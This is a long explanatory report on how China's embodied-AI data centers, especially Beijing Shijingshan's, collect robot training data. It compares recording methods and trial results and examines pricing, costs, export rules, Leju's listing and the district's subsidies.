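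A bigger weakness is that paid work is repetitive. An operator who has to finish a customer's order will use the movement that worked last time, and a robot that stocks the same shelf for a month mostly records the same thing. Lin and colleagues found that extra demonstrations with one object in one room soon stop helping. There is no obvious reason why a work site should be different, so the valuable hours of recording are those in which something goes wrong.

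RealMan's newest arrangement might collect those hours more cheaply. At a logistics fair in November, the company showed robots that pick warehouse goods on their own and said its network lets one person manage several machines, according to 紫牛新闻's *睿尔曼智能亮相CeMAT ASIA 2026，“远程+自主+集群协同”作业模式赋能物流机器人规模化落地* (2026). This is the company's description of its own exhibit. If people take over only when a robot gets stuck, most recordings of human control will be of difficult moments. Because the robots are all RealMan's, another manufacturer using the data would face the same embodiment gap as with the mock-room data.

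A compromise is to train robots in real rooms without customers. In Beijing's Haidian district, trainers guide robots through washing cups, preparing meals and making beds in two apartments built for human tenants, as the city's investment website reported in *Robots Move into Talent Apartments in Beijing* (2026). The apartments have real clutter and awkward corners, and delays don't inconvenience anyone. But two apartments are far fewer than the roughly 100 locations that Physical Intelligence needed for its household robots.

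### Recording people without a robot

Collectors can also record people without using a robot, which is much faster. *HubEgo-100K* (2026) cites the EgoMimic project, in which people made 1,400 demonstrations an hour with their own hands and 135 an hour by controlling a robot.

Staff at the rebuilt phase one wear motion-capture equipment. Sensors on the body, or cameras around it, track the limbs, and software fits a moving skeleton to the measurements, then rescales it to the robot's proportions. Reinforcement learning finds motor commands that follow the movement without tipping the robot over. Yicai's reporter saw a separate area for data on the robot's "cerebellum", the industry's term for its balance and coordination software.

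The method works well for walking, bending and lifting, but it doesn't capture weight. Someone carrying a 10-kilogram box leans back to balance it. The suit records the posture but not the weight of the box, so a robot that copied the posture with an empty box might topple over. Gloves record finger movements, which matter for robots with complex hands. Xinhua described an exoskeleton platform at the Hangzhou base that maps a person's motion onto 65 robot movements, 42 of them in the hands.

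For work at a table, a handheld gripper is more precise. The person does the job while holding or wearing a gripper like the robot's, with a camera mounted on it. Software works out the gripper's path from how the camera's picture shifts, usually with help from a motion sensor. The file contains this path, how wide the gripper is open, and a close-up view almost the same as the robot's would be. It doesn't record how a robot's arm would have to move, so it can include motions the robot can't copy, such as reaching behind a bottle at an angle its elbow can't manage. Basic versions of the gripper also don't measure force.

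Egocentric data require even less equipment. A person wears a head camera while doing ordinary work, and software estimates the hands' positions in three dimensions. The Chinese company 51World was making 7,000 devices a week for robot-free recording in December 2026, including head cameras, grippers and gloves, and said it still couldn't meet demand. 智东西's *五一视界加码具身智能，发布AperData数采产品矩阵、软件平台AperOS* (2026) gives the company's estimate that hardware is only about 15 percent of the cost of a year's collection. Most of the rest goes on places to record, people and computing.

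Much of the footage is also unusable. Ma and colleagues started with about 104,000 hours and kept 50,000 after removing recordings in which the hands were out of view, the tracking jumped or nothing happened for too long. Even in good footage, fingers disappear behind the object they are holding, and cameras can't measure how hard they press.

### Turning a hand into a gripper

Many robots have two fingers instead of five, so software has to convert the human grasps in a recording into two-fingered ones before these robots can use it.

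Ma and colleagues use the distance between the tips of the thumb and index finger, d, and ignore the other three fingers. The gripper's opening, g, runs from 0 when closed to 1 when fully open:

g = (d − d_closed) / (d_open − d_closed)

If a person's fingertips are 1 centimeter apart when the hand is closed and 11 centimeters apart when it is open, picking up an egg 4.5 centimeters wide gives an opening of 0.35. On a robot gripper that opens to 8 centimeters, 0.35 means a gap of 2.8 centimeters, which breaks the egg. A few demonstrations on the robot itself can teach the model the right opening for that gripper.

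Some of what the hand did is permanently lost. The other fingers may have been supporting the egg from below, but a gripper pinches it at only two points, so the egg can swing around them. A person can also hold a jar in the palm and loosen the lid with the thumb of the same hand, which no value of g can describe.

Positions also need converting. *Open-HumanWAM* expresses every hand and gripper position relative to the camera and gives all the wrists the same axes, so that "forward" means the same thing in each dataset. With 1,000 hours of human recordings from four sources, this step alone raised the success rate in fully randomized simulated scenes from 18.0 to 26.4 percent. *UMI-Live for In-The-Wild Bimanual Robotics Data Collection* (2026) calculates a robot's gripper positions from its joint angles, which puts teleoperated recordings in the same format as those from handheld grippers.

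### Filming a scene from every side

The ring of cameras in the rebuilt phase one records the whole scene rather than one person's movements. Software builds a model of the scene from many soft-edged blobs of color. Each blob is a Gaussian, densest in the middle and fading outward along a bell curve, and has its own position, size, tilt, color and transparency. The software repeatedly draws the scene as each camera would see it, compares the drawing with what that camera filmed, and adjusts the blobs slightly to reduce the difference.

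Once the drawings match from every side, the software can draw the scene from places where no camera stood, such as the height of a robot's head. To show movement, the software lets the blobs shift and stretch as a shirt folds or a hand closes. According to Beijing Daily, the operators want to film activities including cooking, cleaning, home care, sewing, packing and assembly.

Developers can edit such a model before training on it. *See Once, Then Act* (2025) used a similar reconstruction to replace the person with a robot, then redrew the scene with different camera angles, tabletops and lighting. It turned 7,421 videos of people into 89,736 paired training examples, about 12 for each video. Redrawing scenes addresses RealMan's complaint about fixed lighting without requiring new recordings, although the movement in each scene stays the same.

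The world model that phase one's operators plan to use is supposed to go further and predict what would happen if the cup stood somewhere else or the hand pushed harder. Other Beijing developers are working on the same idea. WoW, a world model from the Beijing Innovation Center of Humanoid Robotics, briefly led a ranking of how well such models generate data, as the city government reported in *Beijing's Embodied World Model for Humanoid Robots Tops Industrial Data Engine Leaderboard* (2026).

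The generated scenes are least reliable at depicting physical contact. Film of a shirt shows how the cloth moved but not how stiff it was, and a full cup looks much like an empty one, so the model has to estimate stiffness and weight. If it shows a cup sliding when a real one would tip over, that mistake goes into the training data. Phase one's operators have not published results for any robot trained on their generated scenes.

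The number of generated hours also means little because they are so easy to produce. The company 影溯 has opened a simulation-based data center in Hangzhou and hopes to generate a million hours in a month, as many as the whole industry gathered in two years, according to *全行业两年攒下百万小时数据，影溯想 1 个月生产完* (幸, 2026). About 1,400 simulated robots running around the clock at normal speed would be enough. The target may well be realistic, but the value of those hours depends entirely on how closely the simulated objects behave like real ones.

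### Trials against teleoperation

Simple AI's *HiFi-UMI* (2026) comes closest to directly testing whether people can replace teleoperated robots as the source of demonstrations. The company collected data for four jobs: wiping a stain, folding a shirt, inserting a remote control into a box, and sorting fruit and vegetables. It tuned one copy of each of three models on recordings from handheld grippers and another copy on teleoperated recordings. Each copy made 40 attempts at each job on a real robot.

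| Model | Tuned on handheld-gripper data | Tuned on teleoperated data |
|---|---|---|
| StarVLA-QwenPI | 51.3% | 53.8% |
| OpenPI-π0.5 | 77.5% | 74.4% |
| LingBot-VA | 56.9% | 57.5% |

The differences are small enough to be due to chance. The handheld result is more impressive because only the teleoperated data came from the room used for the test. But the handheld versions had about 3,200 recordings per job, while the teleoperated ones had about 300. Simple AI defends this as a comparison of practical methods, since a usable teleoperated recording took several times as long to make. That is fair for a buyer deciding which method to pay for, but it doesn't show that a handheld recording is worth as much as a teleoperated one.

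In the same study, π0.5's success rate on the remote-control job rose from 37.5 percent with 400 handheld recordings to 85 percent with 3,200. Doubling the number again brought no improvement. *HandUMI* (2026) found a similar threshold with a gripper worn on the hand. A small model trained on 101 recordings of towel folding failed all 20 attempts, while one trained on 562 succeeded in 12 of 20. The larger set also came from more recording sessions, so the extra recordings may not explain the whole gain.

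Ma and colleagues trained models on equal hours of either human video or robot recordings, tuned each model with 50 robot demonstrations per task, and tested them on 50 simulated tasks. With 5,000 hours of data, the model trained on human video succeeded in 27.6 percent of attempts in fully randomized scenes, compared with 22.4 percent for the model trained on robot data. Even 1,000 hours of human video did better than 5,000 hours of robot data. With only 100 hours, robot data had a slight advantage in the randomized scenes.

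The likely reason is variety, since the 5,000 hours of human video covered nearly 3,000 scenes, far more than any training center could build. The robot recordings also came mostly from different types of robot than the one tested, so recordings from the same model might have done better.

Training on video of people also restored most of the robot's lost performance in the tablecloth experiment. After 50,000 hours of this video, the robot succeeded in 67.5 percent of attempts with the new tablecloth and lighting, up from 2.5 percent. RealMan was therefore right about the problem, but sending robots out to work is not the only way to solve it.

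### Trials that mix the sources

In practice, developers combine whatever data they can get. *One Policy, Many Embodiments* (2026) used about 6,400 hours of training data, of which 59 percent was simulated, 37 percent was human video and only 4 percent came from real robots. *GigaWorld-Policy-0.6* (2026) kept its robot and simulated data fixed and added human recordings in four steps, up to 7,831 hours. Success on four real tasks rose at every step.

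Ma and colleagues added 45,900 hours of human video to the 14,600 hours of robot data used to train a model. Success on 20 real tasks, with no tuning for any of them, rose from 20.0 to 30.5 percent, though the robot still failed more than two-thirds of the time.

The best mix of human and robot data is unsettled. *HumanEgo* (2026) fixed the total recording time at 30 minutes for one job, serving bread. Success was 65 percent with robot data alone and rose with every increase in the human share, reaching 95 percent with no robot data. DexWild, a study cited in *HubEgo-100K*, found that adding human data from 93 places nearly quadrupled success in unfamiliar ones, but that too high a share of human data made the robot worse. Both results can be right, because *HumanEgo* tested a single simple job with a method built for human video.

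The gain from human data also depends on the training method. In *EgoLAP* (2026), human data added 19.9 percentage points on 14 simulated tasks when the model also learned to reason about its movements, and 9.2 when it didn't. A center that sells human recordings can't promise a particular improvement, because the gain depends so much on how the customer uses them.

### Do human recordings suit every brand?

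Shi Guangyao, whose company supports the rebuilt phase one, said that its human-centered recordings suit robots of different brands. The best support for this is *EgoScale* (2026), whose model learned from more than 20,000 hours of human video, then from a small amount of matched human and robot data. The model transferred to robots whose arms and hands differed substantially.

That is weaker than saying they work on any robot as delivered. EgoScale needed some robot data, and so did Ma and colleagues to get their higher success rates. *HiFi-UMI* needed no robot demonstrations for its four jobs, but its robot carried the same gripper and wrist cameras that people had used for recording, so it wasn't a test across brands. *HumanEgo* managed one job without robot demonstrations.

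These experiments also mostly involve hands working at a table. Phase one's staff record whole-body movements, such as walking around obstacles and carrying boxes, and a movement that keeps one robot upright may tip over another with shorter legs or a heavier battery. Shi's claim is plausible for broad training but unproven for finished skills. If it holds only for broad training, the center could sell the same human recordings to many customers, but each customer would still need some recordings made on its own robot.

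No source gives costs for all the methods on the same basis, so the cost column is only a rough ranking. The other columns are also judgments, based on the evidence available in late 2026.

| Method | Cost | Realism | Physical detail | Transfer to other robots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teleoperation in mock rooms | High; each recording occupies a robot and one or two people | Limited to what staff think to stage | Joint angles and commands, sometimes touch | Helps with broad training; finished skills transfer badly |
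| Remote operation at work sites | High at first; customers' fees may offset it | High, but repetitive | The same, plus genuine faults | The same |
| Motion-capture suits | Medium | Real movements, usually in a studio | Whole-body posture, without weight or force | Needs conversion for each body |
| Handheld grippers | Fairly low | High; people can record almost anywhere | Precise gripper path, usually without force | Good if the robot has the same gripper and cameras |
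| Egocentric video | Lowest per hour recorded, before filtering and computing | Highest variety | Estimated hand positions, without force | Broad, but usually needs some robot data |
| 4D capture with a world model | High to set up, low for each extra variation | Real scenes with generated changes | Shape and movement; the model guesses at weight and friction | Can insert different robots; little tested on real ones |

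## What the center sells, to whom and at what price

### Three groups of customers

Zhu Kai divides the center's clients into three main groups, according to Sputnik. Industrial companies want a robot to do a job at a particular workstation, developers of embodied AI models want training data, and data-trading platforms list data products for others to buy. None of the center's sales contracts is public, so the best guide to its likely terms is how other Chinese companies buy and sell the same things.

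A factory needs a robot that can handle the factory's parts, and files of joint angles are of little use without tuning and a test at the workstation. Beijing Daily reported in September that the three phases now cover the whole chain from recording to deployment. The factory's risk depends on how much of that chain it buys. If it buys only the recordings, it has paid even if the robot never works. If it pays only after the robot has run for a month without help, whoever promised a working robot bears the loss if it fails. The second contract is much better for the factory, but it would be risky to offer while so few humanoid robots work reliably on production lines.

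Wuxi, a city near Shanghai, has tried another arrangement. 斯马克开源's *当地方政府成为机器人的第一大客户* (2026), an opinion column, reports that Wuxi Data Group gives companies credit toward computing or model subscriptions when they open their workstations for recording, and that they can also receive a share of the income from the data. A factory risks little money this way, but it hands over a detailed record of how its workers do their jobs.

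Model developers can buy a ready-made dataset or order a custom one. The China Daily article that BCCCI reposted lists supplying datasets to AI developers as one of three uses for phase three's recordings. A developer can inspect a ready-made set before buying it, but the objects and robots may not match its own. With a custom set it chooses both, and it usually doesn't pay until it has seen the result. According to Caijing's *数采商眼里的具身智能* (2026), most deals in the trade involve no advance payment. The seller delivers a sample or the whole batch, and the buyer checks part of it before deciding whether to pay. Some buyers also use software to look for overlap with data they already own. The article relies largely on a data trader with the pseudonym Lao Tai, who manages more than 1,000 collectors across China.

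The seller bears the risk that the buyer will reject the data. *一小时10元，她把自己卖给机器人* (易, 2026) reports that customers return batches that have passed a first inspection, because the movement information is incomplete or the task doesn't match the request. By then the seller has already paid for the staff, equipment and processing.

Once the buyer accepts a batch, the buyer bears the risk of poor data, and the potential loss is much larger. Li Yonglu, an associate professor at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, said in The Paper's *具身数采隐性账本高昂* (2026) that each badly chosen hour of data can cost 20 to 30 times as much in computing before a team discovers the mistake. For an hour that cost 1,000 yuan, that would be 20,000 to 30,000 yuan, so a discount on poor data is worth very little to the buyer.

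Custom data can also fail in ways that an inspection misses. Huang Yongtao, chief data scientist at Robbyant, told the same event about a simple parcel-grasping task. The people recording it moved in different ways, and some were slow and hesitant, so the model learned to hesitate and stop halfway through a reach. The team had its fastest recorder record several hundred new demonstrations, and training then succeeded. The hesitant recordings were complete, so a check for dropped frames and wrong labels would probably have passed them.

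A data-trading platform is only a sales channel, so the center pays for the recordings first and loses the money if nobody buys them. Xinhua reported in September that Shijingshan had listed more than 200 data products, but not how many were robot recordings or how many had sold. In early 2026 the company 箸境智能 sold a dataset of about 25,000 entries, covering offices, shops, restaurants and housework, through the Jiangsu Data Exchange. 斯马克开源 calls it the first such sale in China. Phase two of the center has a stated output of 24,000 entries per working day, so a site of that size could produce the whole dataset in about one day.

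### What sharing saves, and when

A shared center can move its robots, rooms and staff from one customer's project to the next, while a robot maker's own center may sit idle between projects. Sharing also lowers the cost of testing an idea. Yang Jiandang, whose company teaches robots to run a restaurant kitchen at the Hangzhou base, told Xinhua that developing such an application from scratch could cost several million yuan, but that the base's facilities allow a cheaper feasibility test first. Chingmu and a maker of robotic hands in the same building can re-record faulty data on the day they find the fault.

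A simple formula shows what the saving depends on:

c = (F/N + v)/k + a

Here c is the cost of supplying one entry to one customer, F is the yearly cost of the robots and rooms, N is the number of entries recorded in a year, and v is the labor cost of each entry. The number of customers who buy the same entry is k, and a is the cost of adapting it for each of them. The cost per customer is low when the center records many entries a year (a large N), several customers can use the same recordings (a large k), and common formats keep the adaptation simple (a small a).

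Li told The Paper that collection teams like to record as much as possible in one scene, because this spreads the cost of setting it up. This is the easiest way to keep a center busy, but it can make the data harder to reuse, because model teams want varied tasks, movements and surroundings. If a center records 1,250 nearly identical attempts, its cost per entry is low, but customers may want only the first 50.

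Copying also limits how often a center can sell the same recording. Lao Tai's contracts usually forbid customers to resell the data, but the ban is hard to enforce: "You sell it once, he can sell it five times." One robot maker told Lao Tai that it planned to earn income before its stock market listing by reselling the data it bought. The center would then be competing with its own customer to sell the same recordings. A customer that pays for custom data may also insist that nobody else gets it, which sets k at 1.

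Incompatible data formats are an easier problem to fix. Different robots store their data differently, and Caijing reports that this makes a center's recordings hard to sell to anyone but the maker of its robots. In April 2026 China launched the first international standard for humanoid robot datasets, according to the Pudong government's *China leads in establishing first global standard for humanoid robot data* (2026). An international working group on standards has 58 experts from 12 countries and regions. Such a standard can make files easier to open and combine, which lowers a, but it doesn't address the embodiment gap, which will still limit k.

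Some suppliers are already trying to sell one dataset to many teams. Dong Xiaochao, an exhibitor at September's trade fair, said in CCTV's *具身智能全产业链集中亮相服贸会 人形机器人成亮点* (2026) that Dong's company was turning its data into standardized products for this purpose. The company has also given away more than 100,000 hours of recordings of people from 15,000 scenes. The center hopes to sell the recordings of people from its rebuilt phase one to many teams too. If those recordings suit many brands of robot, selling them repeatedly would help the center's finances more than recording faster, because a second buyer costs almost nothing to serve.

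### Prices in 2026

Data is priced by the hour on the market, but the center counts its output in entries. These are the prices reported in October and November 2026.

| Type of data | Yuan per hour | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| Teleoperated robot | 500–1,000 | The Paper, 易, Caijing |
| Recorded without a robot, with portable equipment | 100–200 or 100–300 | The Paper; 易 |
| Human recordings with two cameras, gloves and labels | 150–200 | Caijing |
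| Egocentric video from one camera, unprocessed | 30 asked, 15–20 paid | Caijing |
| Video of unknown origin | 3–5 | Caijing |

Handheld grippers are in the second row because none of the three articles gives a separate price for them. All three give the figure of 500 to 1,000 yuan (about 75 to 150 US dollars), but it is probably a common rule of thumb rather than the result of three separate surveys. It is also closer to an asking price than to what buyers pay. Lao Tai knows of centers that spend 500 to 1,000 yuan to produce an hour of data, offer it for a few hundred and still can't find a buyer.

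Prices for egocentric video have collapsed. By Lao Tai's account, an hour from a single camera sold for more than 200 yuan in 2025, a little over 100 in 2026, and only 15 or 20 by October. Li put the lowest production cost in the industry at 40 to 50 yuan an hour, and processing costs about as much again, so unprocessed video sells for less than it costs to make. Lao Tai pays small-town shops 30 to 35 yuan an hour to let him record there. He says single-digit prices usually come from long chains of subcontractors or from copies that somebody kept and resold. Honest collectors can't match the price of these copies because copying costs nothing.

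A developer can now buy roughly 25 to 65 hours of unprocessed egocentric video for the price of one hour of teleoperated robot data. Ma and colleagues found that human video was at least as useful as robot data for broad training once there was enough of it. On that evidence, a developer with a limited budget should buy video for the first stage of training and save robot recordings for tuning or for tasks where touch matters. 易 expects common household footage to get cheaper and data on complex tasks, rare settings and touch to earn a premium, which favors phase three over phase two.

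### What an entry costs in phase two

Phase two's total investment was about 83.19 million yuan (12 million US dollars), according to tender records that Yicai found. A district-owned company held the tender, and Leju won it. If the site records 6 million entries a year for five years, the investment comes to about 2.8 yuan per entry. If it records half as many, the figure is about 5.5 yuan.

Wages are an additional cost. Suppose that each of the site's roughly 200 trainers costs an illustrative 100,000 yuan a year, including insurance, and that the site keeps them all when business is slow. To compare the result with market prices, suppose also that an entry lasts 42 seconds, the average length of a recording in Leju's factory dataset.

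| | 6 million entries a year | 3 million entries a year |
|---|---|---|
| Investment per entry | 2.8 yuan | 5.5 yuan |
| Trainers per entry | 3.3 yuan | 6.7 yuan |
| Total per entry | 6.1 yuan | 12.2 yuan |
| Total per hour of data | About 520 yuan | About 1,050 yuan |

These totals leave out rent, repairs, electricity, labeling and the cost of finding customers. Without those costs, a site running at full capacity would lose a little money at 500 yuan an hour and make a good profit at 1,000. At half capacity, it would lose money at either price. The range is close to the production costs that Lao Tai gave for other centers, which suggests the assumptions are roughly right.

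Unsold entries have the same effect as idle robots. If phase two records 6 million entries and sells half of them, each entry sold has to cover 12.2 yuan of costs. If two customers each buy every entry, each sale has to cover only about 3.1 yuan, plus the cost of adapting the entry.

The length of an entry matters even more. At market prices, a 7-second entry would sell for 1 to 2 yuan, which doesn't cover the investment. The center could charge more for short recordings that are hard to get, such as those of a plug entering a socket.

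Five years may also be too long. Phase one used its first method for about 17 months. If the center had to replace everything in phase two after about 17 months too, the investment would come to 9.8 yuan per entry at full output. Leju's robots will probably last longer, but customers' needs may change before the robots wear out.

### The need for data and the evidence of sales

Zhu's claim that supply meets less than 1 percent of demand matches a July estimate by Guizhou province's big data bureau, cited by Caijing. But both refer to what developers need rather than what they can pay for, so a business could get few orders even if the need is enormous.

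Phase one aims to sell 1 million entries a year. If each lasts 42 seconds, that is about 11,700 hours of data, worth 6 to 12 million yuan at the usual price for robot data. The district hopes for a market of 5 billion yuan. To reach that from data alone, companies in Shijingshan would have to sell at least 5 million hours a year, about 70 times phase two's output at full use. The district presumably counted other services too, but 易 cites an October forecast by Zheshang Securities, a Chinese brokerage, that the entire country's market for collecting embodied AI data will be 2.1 billion yuan in 2026.

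No sales figure for phase one is public, and the project's lead company could not verify what RealMan said it had sold. People in the industry told Yicai that training centers' data had become harder to sell in 2026 because models trained on it did not generalize well. Lao Tai's unsold recordings also suggest that such data is hard to sell, although he competes with the centers and has turned to cheaper methods himself. 定焦One's *帮机器人“搞数据”* (2026), a July article on data companies, described a field with eager investors but only a handful of customers.

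Customers elsewhere do pay for data, mostly for recordings of people. Maxinsights, a Silicon Valley company, pays people to film themselves cooking and cleaning. 钛媒体's *对话Maxinsights* reports that the company's annualized revenue rose from 1 million to 250 million US dollars within a year. Annualized revenue projects a recent period over twelve months, so the company may not have earned that much yet. In China, the motion-capture company Noitom told 易 that single orders were growing from tens of thousands of hours toward a million. Wuxi's program, which aims for a million hours, had signed 20 customers for only 30,000 hours by June. At 100 to 300 yuan an hour, those orders would be worth 3 to 9 million yuan.

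Developers have good reason to buy this kind of data. In November Nvidia released GR00T 2, a robot model trained partly on more than 400,000 hours of egocentric video. According to 易, the model's average progress on 72 tasks rose from 50 percent without the video to 70 percent with all of it.

A shortage of one kind of recording can therefore exist alongside a glut of another. Developers lack the varied recordings that make robots more reliable, while some centers have rooms full of equipment for making repetitive ones. Zhu's claim may well be true of varied recordings, but it is weak evidence that customers will buy what phase two makes.

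Demand could also fall in 2027. Lao Tai expects robot makers to end 2026 with hundreds of thousands of hours of data or more, then spend three to six months cleaning it and training models on it. They may buy little in those months, and if the models don't improve, they may not start buying again. He has also seen model developers bring cleaning, labeling and inspection back in-house, because they have the staff and computing power and know which formats they need. Sputnik, however, described those steps as specialized services splitting off from robot companies. If Lao Tai's customers are typical, outside suppliers will keep the recording work but lose some of the better-paid steps that follow it.

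More free data is also coming. Yicai reported on 2 December that Beijing's industrial data plan for 2026 to 2028 includes an open-source platform for embodied AI data and a national-level training ground for humanoid robots. The platform would help developers who can't afford to buy recordings, but it would also make ordinary recordings, including those from Shijingshan, harder to sell.

### Selling data abroad

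The cross-border platform opened on 9 September at a forum during the services trade fair. Beijing Shijingshan Science and Technology Innovation Group built it with China Telecom's Beijing branch. The group belongs to the district and is also one of the two lead companies of phase three, so it runs the marketplace and has its own data to sell there.

*2026年服贸会｜AI重塑服务贸易的形态与边界* (张 and 尹, 2026) divides a sale into eight steps. The seller lists a product, the buyer places an order, and the platform handles a compliance assessment, the contract, payment, encrypted transfer and delivery abroad. Finally, the buyer accepts the data and the platform files the records. Payment comes before delivery, the reverse of what Lao Tai describes in China. A foreign customer would therefore take on more risk than a Chinese one, unless the platform holds the money until the buyer accepts the data. A trial could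 reduce that risk. *京石科创携手北京电信 建设具身智能数据要素跨境流通服务平台* (2026), a June press release on China.com, shows a "data sandbox", a closed environment where customers can normally work with data without taking a copy away.

The compliance assessment has to cover three Chinese laws: the Cybersecurity Law, the Data Security Law and the Personal Information Protection Law. In March 2024 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, issued rules on how these laws apply to data leaving the country. Files can generally leave without special clearance if they contain neither personal information nor "important data", the legal term for data that could endanger national security, the economy or public safety if leaked.

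Exporting important data requires a security assessment by the regulator. So does exporting ordinary personal information on more than 1 million people in a calendar year, or sensitive information on more than 10,000. For smaller amounts of sensitive information, or ordinary information on 100,000 to 1 million people, the exporter can sign a standard contract with the recipient or obtain a certification. Ordinary information on fewer than 100,000 people is exempt from all three procedures.

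Under these rules, joint angles from a Kuavo robot moving a medicine box in a mock room should be easy to export. Recordings of people need more care. The center has far too few trainers to reach the larger thresholds, but film of recognizable faces may count as sensitive biometric information, and if it does, exporting even one person's face can require a standard contract or certification. The center can avoid much of this by blurring faces and removing names from motion-capture files. Recordings from real factories may show details of a production process that the authorities consider important data, but an exporter doesn't have to treat data as important unless the authorities have told the exporter that it is or have published that classification.

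The press release says the platform will grade each dataset, assess its compliance and determine which export route applies. It will also keep logs and let regulators view the transactions directly. Beijing International Data Cross-border Service, a specialist company, helped work out the procedure. For a small robotics company that has never exported data, the platform's help with exports could be worth more than the list of buyers.

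The first overseas deal that Zhu had expected at the fair was not among the six agreements announced at the launch forum, according to 新京报's *2026服贸会开放合作主题论坛举行，六项合作集中落地* (2026). The six include a platform for robot performances, a biomedical center, a digital art project and a partnership with Beijing Jiaotong University.

张 and 尹 wrote that the platform "has completed" the full cycle from listing to filing, which could suggest that a sale had gone through. 新京报 and Beijing Youth Daily wrote that the platform had built this cycle, which more likely means that the system was ready to use. By early December, no report of an overseas sale had appeared. The center could have signed one privately, but the district had promised a first deal and invited nearly 300 guests to the launch, so it had good reason to announce one.

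## Public money and the dispute over who really buys

### The contract for phase two

The center's data sales are hard to find, but the largest purchase for phase two is on record. Beijing Shijingshan Industrial Development Co., a district-owned company, was the buyer in the 83-million-yuan tender that Leju won, according to Yicai. Leju has since applied to list on ChiNext, the Shenzhen exchange's board for young companies, so its accounts show the seller's side of the deal.

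According to Leju's prospectus, as quoted by 斯马克开源, the sales contract is worth 82.95 million yuan and was still being carried out. Leju booked 33.41 million yuan from this customer in 2025, or 12.94 percent of its revenue. That percentage matches the total revenue of 258.19 million yuan in Orient Securities' *上市保荐书* (2026), the letter that Leju's sponsoring bank filed with the exchange. Beijing Business Today's *机器人上市提速 乐聚仍待盈利拐点* (2026), which also draws on the prospectus, names the district company as Leju's largest customer in 2025.

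Less than half of the contract appears in Leju's 2025 accounts because some of its contracts with data centers have several parts, and Leju books the revenue for each part only after completing it. Leju still had roughly 40 to 50 million yuan to book, depending on whether the contract price includes value-added tax.

Kuavo robots sold for an average of 308,100 yuan in 2025. A hundred of them would cost about 31 million yuan, close to what Leju booked from the district company. If the booked amount was mostly for robots, more than half of the contract covers other things, such as mock rooms, recording equipment and software. This estimate is rough because Leju attributes the low average price partly to those half-finished contracts.

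| Leju | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue, million yuan | 54.0 | 55.5 | 258.2 |
| Net loss, million yuan | 41.1 | 60.1 | 71.2 |
| Gross margin | 50.45% | 44.30% | 40.78% |
| Five largest customers' share of revenue | 53.16% | 14.38% | 34.52% |
| Largest customer | Companies under a development zone in Mianyang, Sichuan | A company under the same zone | Beijing Shijingshan Industrial Development |

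In each of the three years, Leju's largest customer was a company owned by a public body. The Mianyang zone bought again in 2024, so public customers sometimes come back, but Leju's five largest customers together spent only about 8 million yuan with it that year.

Data centers bought 79.9 million yuan worth of Leju's Kuavo robots and related work in 2025. That was nearly 45 percent of Kuavo revenue and 31 percent of Leju's total revenue. 钛媒体's *降价冲销量，乐聚智能IPO的一步险棋* (2026) names two other buyers, a development company in Qingdao and the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence. Factories bought 6.9 million yuan worth, which was 3.88 percent of Kuavo revenue and less than 3 percent of Leju's total. Beijing Business Today incorrectly gives the 3.88 percent as a share of Leju's total revenue.

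Leju is applying under a listing standard that requires at least 200 million yuan of revenue in the latest year, along with a minimum market value and growth rate. It would still have had 225 million yuan without the Shijingshan contract, but only 178 million without any data-center sales, missing the threshold unless it had found other buyers for those robots. Public demand for data centers therefore mattered to the listing as well as to sales.

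That gives investors good reason to ask whether the demand will last, but there is some evidence that the revenue is real. Leju's auditor issued an unqualified opinion on the accounts, and reporters have seen the robots at work in phase two. The Securities Association of China selected Leju for an on-site inspection in June 2026, but it chose the company by drawing lots, so the inspection doesn't imply suspicion.

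### The district's other roles

The district may also own part of Leju. 斯马克开源 reports that the district's state-assets regulator controls both the customer and a Shijingshan fund that holds shares in Leju. This claim is less certain than the sales figures because the column relies on trade-media accounts of the prospectus. It is plausible, since the district's 2024 draft plan included a fund to invest in humanoid robot companies. The fund does not control Leju. According to Orient Securities, Leju has no controlling shareholder, and three individuals jointly control it.

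If the report is right, the district had an interest in both sides of the sale. A large contract raises Leju's revenue shortly before a listing, and a successful listing would raise the value of the fund's shares. This doesn't show that the district overpaid, and one comparison suggests it didn't. Phase two cost about 830,000 yuan per robot, including the rooms and everything else, while a training ground in Hefei with 83 robots cost about 710,000 yuan per robot. Phase two's robots walk on two legs, which may explain the difference, but a single other site is weak evidence of a fair price. The number of rival bids and the tender scores would be better evidence.

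The district also offers grants. In 2025 the committee that runs Shijingshan's science park listed a Leju project on algorithms for running robots among the research it proposed to support. The same committee administers the district's subsidies for humanoid robots.

The detailed terms of these subsidies come from drafts that the district released for comment in 2024. The district government confirmed in January 2025 that it had issued special support policies in 2024, but the final amounts may differ from those in the drafts. The target for attracting companies changed between the draft and final versions of the action plan.

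Under the draft *石景山区人形机器人产业发展支持办法（试行）* (2024), the district could subsidize a shared facility for collecting robot data in one of two ways. If it recognized the facility as a key platform, it could cover up to 30 percent of the total investment, capped at 5 million yuan. If the city or national government already supported the facility, the district could add up to 30 percent of that support, capped at 15 million yuan.

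For phase two, 30 percent of the investment would be about 25 million yuan, so the grant would be capped at 5 million, or 6 percent of the cost. The purchase contract is more than 16 times that cap. To receive the full 15 million by the other route, the site would first need 50 million yuan from a higher level of government. It is not clear whether phase two received either grant.

This fits 斯马克开源's argument that data centers turn cash subsidies into purchase orders. The difference matters a good deal to a company that wants to list its shares, because investors tend to disregard cash grants, which its accounts show as subsidies, when they judge the business. The accounts record a sale to a public buyer as revenue, alongside sales to factories and shops.

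As safeguards under the draft implementing rules, a panel of five technical and financial experts would review each application, applicants would need money of their own, and anyone who obtained a grant by fraud would have to repay it and wait three years before applying again. A data platform had to improve robots' ability to handle complex tasks, but the rules included no way to measure that improvement and set no minimum for data sales or outside users.

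The rules were more specific about companies that operate the district's wider robot industry base. These operators could receive up to 15 million yuan a year, normally for no more than three years. Those scoring at least 80 out of 100 received the full amount, and those scoring 60 to 79 received 70 percent of it. Thirty points depended on the companies the operator had attracted, including their number, capital and patents. An operator could score well by attracting companies, even if those companies sold few robots.

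### National policy and the building boom

Shijingshan was early, but it was following national priorities. China's 15th Five-Year Plan, released in March 2026, calls for coordinated planning of training sites for embodied AI. In January, eight ministries had told the country to build training grounds and pilot-production bases for humanoid robots as part of a program for AI in manufacturing. Orient Securities cites both policies as support for Leju's business.

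In mid-2026 the industry ministry and the national state-assets regulator started a campaign to train robots in real workplaces and build high-quality datasets from real machines, according to STAR Market Daily's *估值泡沫还是真实需求？* (2026). The campaign favors real work sites over the mock rooms where most centers began. Local governments have been enthusiastic about the general direction, and 斯马克开源 counts more than 40 local policy documents between 2024 and June 2026.

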